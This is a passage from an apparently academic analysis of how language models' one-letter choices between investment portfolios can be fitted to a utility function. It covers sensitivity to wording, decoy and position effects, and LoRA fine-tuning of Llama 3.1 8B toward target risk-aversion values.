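The fit also depends on how the pairs are chosen. When Buchanan and Foster drew pairs at random from the same grid, the share of variation explained fell to between 48% and 71%. Some of that fall occurs because random pairs differ less, which leaves less variation to explain. The change in κ is more troubling, because utility matching requires the same κ for every question. κ rose in all seven open models, by 7% in Llama 3.1 8B and by 47% in Qwen 3 8B, whereas β moved by no more than about 12% in any of them. One likely explanation is that log odds level off when the utility difference is large,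 as it often was in the selected pairs.

Wording had a larger effect on β. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment on the open models with two other prompts that contained the same facts. One stripped the question down to a compact table, with entries such as "expected return = 5%". The other kept full sentences but used more neutral words, for instance "select" in place of "choose". The fitted values of β were:

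| Model | Original wording | Compact table | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.00015 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

With the compact table, Llama 3.1 8B shows almost no risk aversion. Ministral 3, the most risk-averse model under the original wording, drops into the middle of the group under both alternatives. The fourfold range therefore describes the models under one particular prompt. The standard errors don't capture this sensitivity to the prompt. Llama's is 0.0004 under the original wording because it measures only how precisely the fit determines β for that prompt.

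The two models whose β changed most also have the smallest values of κ. β is a ratio of two slopes, and when both are close to zero, a small change in either can change the ratio a lot. A large change in β may therefore have little effect on actual choices. In the example pair, Llama's fitted probability of taking the risky portfolio is 47% under the original wording, 52% with the compact table and 50% with neutral sentences. Switching from the original wording to the compact table would reverse its choice at temperature zero, but few people would notice the difference at temperature 1.

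By contrast, Gemma 4's β barely changes, but its fitted probability of taking the same risky portfolio falls from 84% to 79% and 72%. The size of a change in β therefore does not reliably indicate how much the probabilities have changed. A test of utility matching has to report both κ and β, for more than one wording.

### What a one-letter choice leaves out

Buchanan and Foster compare a single-token answer to quick, intuitive human judgement. It shows which option a model favours before any deliberation, and deliberation can change the result. When they let four of the models reason first, β rose in two and fell in the other two. Many people who delegate decisions will use a model that reasons before answering.

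The subject matter is also narrow. Buchanan and Foster note that people's attitudes to risk differ between areas of life, so a β fitted to portfolios may be a poor predictor of how the same model would choose an insurance policy or a medical treatment. Portfolios with two numerical attributes also leave out most of what describes a real option. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) used a more realistic setting, in which models shopped for products. Listing a product first raised GPT-4.1 Nano's chance of choosing it by 90 percentage points and lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 35. Among human shoppers the effect was 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

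The letter may also reflect a typical investor's preference rather than the model's own. The prompt asks the model to choose for "your annual financial portfolio", but the model has no money and its answer has no consequences. A language model learns to continue text, and much of the text about investing recommends some caution. One-letter answers to hypothetical questions do not distinguish a model that favours caution in whatever it does from one that predicts what a typical investor would write, because both could produce the same log odds.

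### Decoys, in people and in models

The added portfolio in the independence test is worse than both of the others, and the score measures how far the odds move but not in which direction. Research on people has mostly studied added options that are worse than one of the originals but not the other. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. Each choice had a target, a competitor that was better than the target on one attribute and worse on another, and sometimes a decoy that was inferior to the target but not to the competitor.

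Almost nobody chose the decoy, but adding it made the target more popular. This attraction effect violates Luce's axiom. In one comparison between groups, 44% chose a particular car without a decoy and 66% chose it when a decoy made it the target. The effect was much weaker when 93 of the students repeated the choices two weeks later without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with decoys and 53% without. Huber and colleagues think many students repeated their earlier answers.

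The attraction effect also has limits. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or otherwise experience at least one attribute, and found no attraction effect in any of them. They then offered gambles that showed the chance of winning either as a number or on a shaded wheel. With numbers, a decoy raised the target's share from 14% to 28% in one study and from 21% to 37% in another. With the wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26% and from 34% to 35%. Portfolios described by percentages use the numeric format, where people are susceptible to decoys.

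In log odds, the rise from 44% to 66% is about 0.9, and the two numerical gambles give shifts of about 0.9 and 0.8. The independence scores of the twelve models correspond to shifts between 0.2 and 2.7, with a median of about 1. These sizes are comparable, though the human figures pool many people and the added options differ in kind. Buchanan and Foster do not report which portfolio gained, so their result cannot count as an attraction effect.

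*Instructed to Bias* (2023) brought the decoy experiment to language models, using the 1982 design. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for four effects known from people. Two of these are attraction, in which a decoy makes the option it resembles more likely to be chosen, and repulsion, in which it makes that option less likely to be chosen. The models showed all four effects, with some differences from the human pattern. Whether a decoy raises or lowers the choice probability of the option it resembles therefore depends on where the decoy lies relative to the other options.

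A model may have read about the famous 1982 experiment, so reusing its test material could also give misleading results. For this reason, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a study of models that imitate particular people, tested for attraction with newly written products.

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) found a pattern consistent with attraction in a simulation where a language model guided travellers choosing among three roads. One road was inferior to another and drew 1% or 2% of the traffic. The road that dominated it drew 74% in one setting and 66% in a second, compared with the 69% and 55% predicted by a conventional traffic model in which the inferior road has no influence. Other differences between the language model and the traffic model may explain part of the gap.

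The odds between two options can also change when no option on the list was designed as a decoy. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which put World Values Survey questions to models, illustrates this with a question about the importance of family. With "not at all important" among the answers, a model might assign 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". With that answer removed, it might assign them 75% and 15%. The odds fall from 12:1 to 5:1, although the removed answer had hardly any probability.

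The most careful measurement comes from Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. Jev classified customers' requests and news stories, which had correct labels. The researchers added an option to the lists, trying it in every position, and measured the log odds of the correct label over its strongest rival. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made almost 300,000 calls. Jev returns slightly different probabilities for identical calls, so they ran every list twice and subtracted the variation between repeats.

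In the two main datasets, every kind of added option moved the odds by more than noise could explain. A label from an unrelated subject shifted the log odds by 0.20 to 0.23, though it took at most 0.1% of the probability. A paraphrase of the rival shifted them by 0.43 to 0.52. Contrary to the attraction effect, an option similar to the rival took probability from the rival and so helped the correct label, by about 0.10 when the added option was listed last. This does not rule out attraction in choices between portfolios, because the similar options were not clearly worse versions of the rival and each question had a right answer.

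The paraphrase plays the role of the blue bus in Debreu's example. Under Luce's axiom, adding a perfect copy of the rival should have cut the correct label's probability from 66% to about 49%, but it fell only to 64%. The paraphrase took its probability almost entirely from the rival, though it received about a third of the rival's share instead of half. Jev thus departs from Luce's axiom partly in the way that Debreu thought reasonable. Debreu's argument does not justify the shift caused by an unrelated label.

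Longer lists made the distortion worse. With 255 options, most of them from unrelated subjects, the log odds differed by about 1.0 from their value on the two-item list. Rajput and colleagues also ran two smaller models on the same material. Kev-4B scores each option separately, and one added option moved its log odds by only 0.01 to 0.03. Qwen3.5-4B-Base received the whole list in its prompt, as the models in the portfolio experiment did, and its log odds moved by 0.70 to 1.10.

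## Whether order effects show indifference or a separate bias

When a question allows only A or B as an answer, someone who values the two options equally still has to pick a letter, and might as well pick the same one every time. *Utility Engineering* argues that language models do this too. On this reading, a model that answers A in both orders is expressing indifference between the options. Alternatively, the model may be biased towards one position or letter on every question, with this bias deciding the answer only when the model's preference is too weak to overcome it.

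A researcher should record a tie if the model's answers change with option order because it is indifferent. But if they change because the model is biased toward one position, it may still prefer one of the options, and recording a tie would discard that preference.

### The evidence for indifference

The paper's main example is GPT-4o's choice between money and a car. When the amount was $3,000, GPT-4o answered A regardless of which option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Its choices therefore respond sensibly to the amount, and it answers A in both orders only when the two options are close in value.

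Results were similar on a small random sample of pairs where the models had no firm preference. GPT-4o often favoured A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. According to the paper, a model's order effects tend to point the same way on all of its uncertain pairs, as one would expect if the letter were a placeholder for indifference. Larger models also choose the same outcome in both orders more often.

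The statistical evidence comes from averaging over the two orders. The researchers ran each prompt ten times. If GPT-4o answers A every time, the money gets all ten choices in one order and none in the other, so pooling the orders gives it 10 out of 20, and the fit treats the pair as a 50–50 choice. Without pooling, the data from one order would show the money winning all ten times, and the fit would have to move the two utilities far apart, even if comparisons with other outcomes put them close together. *Utility Engineering* fitted utilities with and without pooling for a wide range of models, and the pooled fits predicted held-out choices markedly better. If the researchers also pooled the held-out answers, part of the improvement may come from pooled answers being easier to predict.

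### Why a constant lean predicts the same results

If the log odds are again the sum of a content part q and a constant order part b, the model picks the same letter in both orders exactly when q is smaller in size than b. A model with a constant lean toward A therefore answers A in both orders when its preference is weak and chooses by content when it is strong. GPT-4o showed this pattern with the car.

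The car example also bounds the dollar value of being listed first. GPT-4o switched from the car to the money between $1,000 and $3,000 when the money was listed first, and between $3,000 and $10,000 when it was listed second. One can describe the gap between the two switching points as a zone of indifference or as the extra money needed to make up for being listed second. Three amounts are too few to tell which description is better.

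The trend with model size is equally ambiguous, because order effects would also become rarer if preferences grew stronger while the lean toward one position stayed the same. The better held-out fit doesn't settle the question either, because pooling largely cancels the order part whatever its source, and so should improve the fit under either reading. The improvement is good evidence that the order part is not a preference about the outcomes, but it doesn't show that the content part is zero.

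If the lean is real, pooling understates preferences, as it did slightly in the earlier portfolio example. The table shows how large the loss becomes for an option X when the order part is 3:

| Content part in favour of X | X chosen when listed at A | X chosen when listed at B | Pooled | With no order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 73% |
| 2 | 99% | 27% | 63% | 88% |
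| 4 | 100% | 73% | 87% | 98% |

A true tie comes out correctly. A content part of 1, which would give one option 73% of the choices if order had no influence, looks almost like a tie. This seriously distorts utility matching because it shrinks moderate preferences more than strong ones, which makes κ seem to vary with the size of the utility difference. The position-corrected gap recovers q in every row, but ten answers per order are too few to calculate it reliably when nearly all of them are A.

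### Giving each place its own utility

Averaging also assumes that the order effect carries no useful information. A critic of the paper objected that its size and direction vary from question to question, so an outcome may gain from being listed at A in one comparison and at B in another. The critic suggested fitting a separate utility for each outcome in each place, such as "$3,000, listed at A" and "$3,000, listed at B". The difference between the two would measure the place's effect on utility. In a second version, which allows for changes of direction, the two copies would be "in the place that the order effect favours for this pair" and "in the other place".

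The reply was that people who are indifferent between options also tend to default to one letter. The critic found this plausible but had doubts about whether the test was a good idea.

One test gives each outcome two utilities, one for when it is listed as A and one for when it is listed as B. Ten outcomes, each paired with every other in both orders, give 90 log odds. The test fits these with only 19 free utility differences, which leaves 71 degrees of freedom to check the fit. If the order effect is a constant bias, every outcome should gain the same amount from being listed as A. Unequal gains would show that the position-corrected utility gap is biased. If the models instead use a letter to express indifference, no set of gains attached to single outcomes should fit well, because indifference depends on both outcomes in a pair. For example, $3,000 would gain a lot from its position when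 compared with a car, but nothing when compared with a holiday worth ten times as much.

### Order effects in easy and hard portfolio choices

Buchanan and Foster measured how often order decides the answer, using pairs from their transitivity test. Each of the seven open-weight models received 180 pairs in which one portfolio dominates the other, 180 in which the two trade return against risk, and 180 in which they have equal utility under the formula. They counted the pairs in which the same letter won in both orders. This happened in none of the 1,260 dominance comparisons, 14% of the trade-offs and 42% of the pairs with equal utility. The average size of the position-corrected gap fell from 6.1 logit units for dominance pairs to 4.2 for trade-offs and 1.8 for pairs with equal utility.

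This pattern could come from a bias toward A that matters only when preference is weak, or from a habit of answering A when indifferent. The corrected gap of 1.8 on the pairs with equal utility corresponds to a probability of 86%, so on many of these pairs the models had a clear preference that the formula missed.

Identical portfolios are a better test, because their content part is zero. If the lean were constant, it would be the same size there as elsewhere, which was not the case for Qwen 3 14B. The reflexivity scores, converted to log odds, extend that comparison to all seven models:

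| Model | Same letter wins, trade-offs | Same letter wins, equal utility | Average order part, main fit | Size of order part, identical portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 16% | 39% | +1.4 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20% | 53% | +0.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4% | 36% | −0.6 | over 10 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 9% | 43% | +0.4 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18% | 27% | +0.7 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 38% | +0.2 | 0.3 |
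| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 59% | +0.6 | 1.9 |

A plus sign means a lean towards A. In four of the models, the order part is at least five times as large for identical portfolios as it is on average in the main fit. This is the best support in the portfolio data for the indifference reading, since an exact tie seems to increase the order effect in a way that other choices don't. Some of the contrast may be spurious, because positive and negative values cancel in the average but not in the last column. A model may also be responding to the oddity of a choice between identical options. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B show little or no increase for identical portfolios.

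Order effects change with the wording of the question, which complicates the interpretation that they show indifference. Two identical portfolios are equally good however the question describes them, so a model with a stable way of expressing indifference should show a similar order effect under different wordings. Ministral's order part on identical portfolios fell from 3.1 to 0.6 when a compact table replaced full sentences. Gemma 2's rose from 0.4 to 1.1 with the compact table and to 2.4 with the neutral sentences. If these models are expressing indifference, how strongly they do so depends heavily on incidental wording.

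According to the study's main text, the bias appears only when the portfolios are identical, and so has no economic consequences, because either answer gives the same portfolio. The appendix contradicts this. The two portfolios in a trade-off differ, yet the order of the list determined which one the model favoured in 14% of trade-offs. An investor who delegated those choices would end up with a different portfolio if someone swapped the order of the two options.

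### How the order part varies

A constant lean fits the overall pattern but not the differences between models. Dividing a model's average order part by its κ gives the lean in units of utility. The larger this ratio, the more trade-offs order should decide. As expected, Gemma 4 has the smallest ratio, 0.4, and the lowest rate of trade-offs decided by order. But Qwen 3 8B has the second-smallest ratio, 1.0, and the highest rate, while Llama 3.1 8B has the largest ratio, 4.5, and an average rate.

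For Qwen 3 8B, the explanation may be that it leans towards A on some pairs and towards B on others, and these leans offset each other in the average. Buchanan and Foster re-estimated the order part on ten random samples of pairs from the same grid of portfolios. The model leaned towards A by 0.3 in the original selection, but towards B by 0.9 to 1.1 in the random samples. Since the logits for a given prompt are fixed, only the choice of pairs can have caused the reversal.

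Each of the other models leans in the same direction throughout, though for some the strength of the lean varies. The researchers used the fitted utilities to predict how difficult each random pair would be, sorted the pairs into thirds by difficulty, and compared the average order part in each third. In Llama 3.1 70B the averages differ by only 0.07, about an eighth of its overall lean. In Gemma 2, Gemma 4 and Ministral the difference is larger than the overall lean. Qwen 3 14B leans towards A throughout the grid, but less strongly when both portfolios are risky.

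This supports the critic's premise that the order effect varies between questions. It also makes the correction from mirrored pairs less reliable, because an order effect that depends on return and risk may also depend on which portfolio is listed first.

### Reasoning before answering

If an order effect expresses indifference, then anything that makes a model more decisive should reduce it. Reasoning first made models more decisive in the portfolio experiment, in the sense that κ rose in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way. The estimated order part grew as well, and by a larger factor than κ:

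| Model | Order part, direct answer | Order part, after reasoning | In utility units, direct | In utility units, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

The change of sign in Qwen 3 8B may have little to do with reasoning, since a different choice of pairs also reversed which position it favored. The increase in all four models is harder to attribute to the choice of pairs. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may justify a choice already determined by position, or may create a new dependence on order.

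The size of the increase probably overstates the effect on choices. Once a model has written a paragraph in favour of one option, it will put nearly all its probability on that option, so the log odds at the final letter are extreme. The average log odds could then be several logits even if the arguments favour the first option only somewhat more often than the second. The share of pairs in which the same letter wins in both orders would be a better measure, but the study reports it only for direct answers.

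### Questions with right answers

Most measurements of order effects use exam questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, took MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and placed the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D. Each model answered at temperature zero. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst accuracy across the four placements, in percentage points. The number after each Qwen3 name is the model's size in billions of weights.

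| Model | Direct answer | Direct, with five examples | Step by step | Step by step, with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
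| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias. But the trend is weak for direct answers, which are closest to the one-letter choices used to measure utilities. Qwen3-235B has a wider spread than every model in the table except the smallest.

A model with a strong lean can also have a narrow spread, because accuracy has a ceiling. A model that is sure of the correct answer to 96% of the questions and always says A on the rest would score 100% when the correct answer is at A and 96% when it is anywhere else. Its spread would be only 4 points, about the same as GPT-5.2's, even though order determined every answer it was unsure about. The questions it is sure about hide the lean, just as dominated portfolios do. Questions about preferences have no such ceiling, so a model that does well on this benchmark may still show large order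 effects when asked what it would choose.

The same argument helps explain why step-by-step answers look so different here. Asking for them narrowed the spread in six of the eight models, left it unchanged in GPT-5.2 and widened it in DeepSeek-V3.2. On an exam question, reasoning can find the right answer and so strengthen the content part, which narrows the spread even if the order part stays the same. A choice between portfolios has no right answer for reasoning to find. Li and colleagues go further and describe models trained to reason at length before answering as almost immune to position bias. Their multiple-choice evidence for this comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which already had a narrow spread without extended reasoning.

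Two of their other results point towards a separate bias. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-1.7B's spread from 15.3 to 56.9 points, and Li and colleagues note that the correct letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed. If the model picks up a habit from those letters, the resulting spread isn't a sign of indifference about the question. When GPT-5.2 answered step by step, its spread also varied with the language of the question, from 3.6 points in English to 6.0 in Arabic and Japanese and 20.8 in Chinese. Order would decide more answers in a language where the model had less knowledge, but it seems unlikely that GPT-5.2 is so much weaker in Chinese than in Arabic. A bias that depends on the language would explain the jump more easily.

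### Tests that could separate the two readings

Using more prices would turn the car example into a test of the two explanations. A researcher could raise the sum from $1,000 to $10,000 in small steps, ask an open-weight model about each amount in both orders, and split its log odds into order and content parts. If the model has a constant order bias, the order part stays level while the content part passes steadily through zero. If it has a special response to indifference, the order part should be largest near the tie and shrink on both sides of it, and the content part should stay close to zero wherever the order part is large.

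The portfolio data almost provide this test. Buchanan and Foster fitted the order part of each pair to a straight-line function of the predicted difficulty of the choice and the pair's location on the grid. The function explained 16% to 31% of the variation, depending on the model. But a straight line can miss a peak at the point of indifference, and because the function combines difficulty with location, we can't tell which of them explained the variation.

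Another approach is to add "no preference" as a third answer. An indifferent model should choose it on the pairs where it previously answered A in both orders, and its remaining choices should show little order effect. If the model has a separate bias, the order effect should persist whenever it picks a portfolio. Because adding any option may shift the odds between the others, the experiment would need a control in which the third answer means something else.

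A third check needs no new questions if the logits are available. It uses only the pairs in which the model favored the same letter in both orders, and tests whether their position-corrected gaps predict the model's choices on other pairs. If the model was indifferent, the gaps should be close to zero and have no predictive value. If they do predict its other choices, the model had preferences on those pairs that were lost when the choices were recorded as 50–50.

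## Training a model's odds to follow a target utility

We don't know an existing model's preferences in advance, so it is hard to tell how much of its log odds reflects them. A trainer who starts from a written utility function knows the correct log odds for every question and can measure how far the model is from them. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 8B. Of their twelve models, it had the flattest probabilities, with a κ of 0.039, and its choices implied a β of 0.0091. They trained one copy towards a β of 0.0045, about half its original risk aversion, and another towards 0.0001, which is close to choosing by expected return alone. They used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones. Training took less than an hour for the first copy and about two and a half hours for the second.

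### The main loss, worked on one pair

Suppose that portfolio A has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and portfolio B has 10% and 30%. Their average squared returns are 464 and 1,000, so the utility of A minus the utility of B is

(8 − 10) − β × (464 − 1,000) = −2 + 536β

A is the better portfolio if β is above 0.0037. The two targets fall on opposite sides of that line:

| | Risk-averse target | Near-neutral target |
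|---|---|---|
| β | 0.0045 | 0.0001 |
| Utility of A − utility of B | 0.41 | −1.95 |
| κ | 0.72 | 1 |
| Target log odds of A over B | 0.30 | −1.95 |
| Target probability of A | 0.574 | 0.125 |

The κ of 0.72 was measured in the finished risk-averse model. Before training, the utilities fitted to Llama's choices gave A a probability of 0.53. Training therefore had to raise that probability slightly in the first copy and lower it below 0.5 in the second.

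Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. Let g be the model's log odds of A over B. The error on one list is

r = g − κ × (utility of A − utility of B)

The main text of the study defines the loss as the average of r². The appendix describes the version used in training, which replaces the square with the Huber loss:

- ρ(r) = r²/2 if r is between −1 and 1
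- ρ(r) = |r| − 1/2 otherwise

On the worked pair, the untrained model's fitted log odds are 0.11. The error is −0.19 against the risk-averse target and 2.06 against the near-neutral one, giving Huber losses of 0.02 and 1.56. For errors larger than 1 in size, the Huber loss grows linearly rather than quadratically, so a few pairs with very large errors can't dominate the training.

Unlike in reward training with a KL penalty, the old log odds do not appear in the loss, so a model that brought the loss to zero would keep none of its earlier preferences or order effect. The training data include each pair in both orders, with opposite targets. On the worked pair, the risk-averse target is 0.30 when A comes first and −0.30 when the portfolios swap letters. A constant lean towards the first letter would be wrong by the same amount in both orders, so the main loss already penalizes it.

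### The added terms

Real training stops short of a zero loss, and the errors that remain can be of a particular kind. A model could get most pairs roughly right and still favour the first letter, put probability on other tokens, or change its odds when a dominated option joins the list. Buchanan and Foster therefore added a term for each of these faults and for several others:

| Term | Loss on one example | Weight |
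|---|---|---|
| Main loss | ρ(g − κ × utility difference) | 1 |
| Identical portfolios | ρ(g) | 0.10 |
| Mirrored pairs | ρ(g + g after swapping) | 0.20 |
| Third option, against the target | ρ(average g over six orders − κ × utility difference) | 0.05 |
| Third option, against the model's own odds | ρ(average g over six orders − g without the third option) | 0.15 |
| Other tokens | −log(probability on the listed letters) | 0.10 for two options, 0.05 for three |
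| Slopes | ρ(actual slope − target slope), averaged over return and risk | 0.10 |
| Cycles | ρ(g for A over B + g for B over C − g for A over C), plus a penalty on signs | 0.10 |
| Paths | Shortfall from crossing zero, plus a penalty on curvature | 0.15 |

These terms change how much each kind of error counts during training. They mostly leave the goal unchanged, because a model that matched the target exactly and answered only with listed letters would bring nearly all of them to zero. The main loss, the slopes and the two-option penalty on other tokens apply from the first training step, and the rest rise to full weight over the first tenth of the run.

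In the mirrored-pair term, g is always the log odds of the letter A over B, so the content part cancels in the sum and leaves twice the order part. The term applies to each pair separately, so it also counts order effects that favour A on some questions and B on others, which would offset each other in an average over all the questions.

The third-option terms use lists such as the worked pair plus a portfolio C with a return of 4% and a standard deviation of 40%, which is worse than A and B on both measures. The training code calculates the log odds of portfolio A over portfolio B in each of the six possible orders, whichever letters label them, and averages the results. One term compares this average with the target of 0.30. The other compares it with the model's own log odds when C is absent, which are held fixed so that training adjusts the three-option answer to fit the two-option answer.

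An average over six orders can hide large differences between them. Log odds of 1.3 in three orders and −0.7 in the other three also average 0.30. Two further terms penalise this spread, but their combined weight is only 0.01. The independence test also corrects for position, so it would largely fail to detect any spread that remained.

The slope term covers the gaps between training examples. It measures how much the log odds change when portfolio A's return rises or falls slightly, then does the same for its standard deviation. Under the portfolio formula, the target slopes are

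- for return: κ × (1 − 2β × return of A)
- for standard deviation: −2κβ × standard deviation of A

For the worked pair, the risk-averse model's logit should rise by 0.67 for each extra point of return and fall by 0.13 for each extra point of standard deviation. The near-neutral model's logit should rise by 1.00 and fall by 0.004.

The first part of the cycle term is the product rule, which none of the six consistency tests checks, so the training was stricter than the testing. The second part adds a penalty unless the log odds favor the better option by at least 0.25. This penalty conflicts slightly with utility matching, since two nearly equal portfolios should have log odds closer to zero than that, but its weight is small.

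For the path term, one portfolio improves in steps from worse than a fixed alternative to better than it. The log odds of choosing the improving portfolio have to start at least 0.05 below zero and end at least 0.05 above, without sharp bends on the way.

The risk-averse copy's training data contained 2,048 ordinary pairs, 2,048 pairs in which one portfolio dominates the other, and 2,048 pairs with equal utility. It also contained 1,024 lists with a dominated third option, 600 slope examples, and 60 pairs that nearly matched on return or on average squared return. For the near-neutral copy, Buchanan and Foster doubled the equal-utility pairs, used 800 nearly matched pairs instead of 60, and went through the data five times instead of twice. Because β is so small for this copy, risk has little effect on the log odds, and the model needs more examples to learn the size of that effect.

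### How close the trained models came

Buchanan and Foster then gave both copies portfolio pairs that they had kept out of the training data, and estimated β and κ in the same way as before:

| Target β | Estimated β (standard error) | Estimated κ (standard error) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 (0.000017) | 0.719 (0.002) | 99.4% |
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 (0.000003) | 1.001 (0.001) | 99.9% |

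Before training, the same utility function explained 89% of the variation in the model's log odds. The share of probability on the listed letters also rose from 90% to over 99%.

Neither target lies within the 95% confidence interval implied by the printed standard errors, although the study says both do. The intervals run from 0.00453 to 0.00459 and from 0.000081 to 0.000093. The misses hardly matter in practice. On the worked pair, the estimated values give A a probability of 0.579 instead of 0.574 in the risk-averse copy, and 0.124 instead of 0.125 in the near-neutral one. The standard errors are tiny because the logits have no sampling noise, so even a trivial departure from the target is statistically significant.

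The near-neutral copy also matched its target scale, with an estimated κ of 1.001 against a target of 1. For the risk-averse copy, the study lists a nominal κ of 0.20 and a rule that sets the scale from the spread of the untrained model's log odds, but not the resulting number. This copy's log odds clearly follow a fixed multiple of the utility difference, but without that number it is impossible to check whether the multiple is the intended one.

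The test was fairly easy because both copies only had to interpolate between values they had trained on. The training portfolios had returns from 2% to 26% and standard deviations from 10% to 80%, which covers more than the full range of the test portfolios.

A change of wording would have been a harder test, but the study tested other wordings, randomly drawn pairs and reasoning before answering only on untrained models. This gap is especially serious for Llama, because before training, the compact table alone had moved its β almost as far as the near-neutral training did. Without a similar test of the trained copies, we can't tell whether the new utility function applies to portfolios in general or only to portfolios described in one kind of sentence.

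### What the full loss changed

Buchanan and Foster compare these two copies with earlier ones that they had trained on a simpler loss, which matched the log odds on pairs but lacked the added terms for order and third options. To make the independence scores comparable, we can again convert them to utility units. Solving the score formula for the shift in log odds and dividing by κ gives

shift in utility units = log(2/score − 1) / κ

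The risk-averse copy trained with the full loss has a score of 0.800, which gives log(1.5) = 0.41 logit units. Dividing this by 0.719 gives 0.56.

| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence | κ | Shift in logit units | Shift in utility units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.16 | 4.1 |
| β = 0.0045, simple loss | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.587 | 0.660 | 0.88 | 1.3 |
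| β = 0.0045, full loss | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.800 | 0.719 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| β = 0.0001, simple loss | 0.606 | 1.000 | 0.355 | 0.733 | 1.53 | 2.1 |
| β = 0.0001, full loss | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 1.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Matching the target odds almost perfectly on two-option lists does not guarantee that the odds will stay the same when more options are added. The simple loss had already produced the right β to four decimal places at both targets, and the utility function explained more than 99.7% of the variation. Yet adding an irrelevant third option moved the log odds of the copies trained with this loss by 0.88 and 1.53 logit units, far more than in the untrained model.

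The full loss greatly reduced these shifts. For the near-neutral copy, the result is good on either scale, and its shift of 0.10 utility units is well below the 0.4 of the best untrained models. The risk-averse copy's results are mixed. Its independence score is 0.800, lower than Llama's 0.920 before training. If two portfolios start at 50–50, adding a worthless third one moves the untrained model to 54–46 and the trained one to 60–40. But the trained model's κ is about eighteen times as large, so 0.41 logit units correspond to much less utility in that model. The third option therefore causes a smaller error in utilities inferred from the trained model's odds, even though it changes the model's sampled answers more often.

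Order effects shrank mainly at the near-neutral target. On identical portfolios, a reflexivity score of 0.606 corresponds to an order effect of about 0.8 logit units, and a score of 0.994 to about 0.01. At the risk-averse target, the simple loss had already removed nearly all of the order effect. Transitivity got slightly worse there despite the cycle term, and five of the 120 sets of three portfolios that could reveal a cycle now did.

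It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the added terms. The simple loss included an estimate of the untrained model's order effect in its target, whereas the full loss set this to zero. That change alone might have reduced order effects in the near-neutral copy. The scale also changed, from 0.733 to 1.001 in that copy. The full loss adds several terms at once, so the comparison can't separate their individual effects.

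### The choice of κ

Buchanan and Foster give a numerical reason for fixing κ at 1 in the near-neutral run. The training used a 16-bit number format in which, for example, a logit between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125. If the target log odds are very small, rounding can swamp them, and the order effect then dominates. They say this happened when the scale came from the untrained model, but their own table makes that explanation doubtful, because rounding doesn't seem to have obscured the utility differences in the simple-loss copy with β = 0.0001. That copy also used a scale from the untrained model, yet it ended with a κ of 0.733, higher than its risk-averse counterpart's, and the utility function explained 99.97% of the variation.

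They also trained near-neutral copies with target values of 2 and 4. The utility shifts below come from the same conversion as before:

| Target κ | Estimated κ | Independence | Shift in logit units | Shift in utility units | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.001 | 0.948 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 2.003 | 0.857 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 3.991 | 0.496 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

All three copies reached the intended scale, so training can control how decisive a model is as well as which portfolios it prefers. But independence fell steeply as κ rose. The study's explanation is that a larger κ makes the model more sensitive to each option's contents, so adding an option makes it reassess the others.

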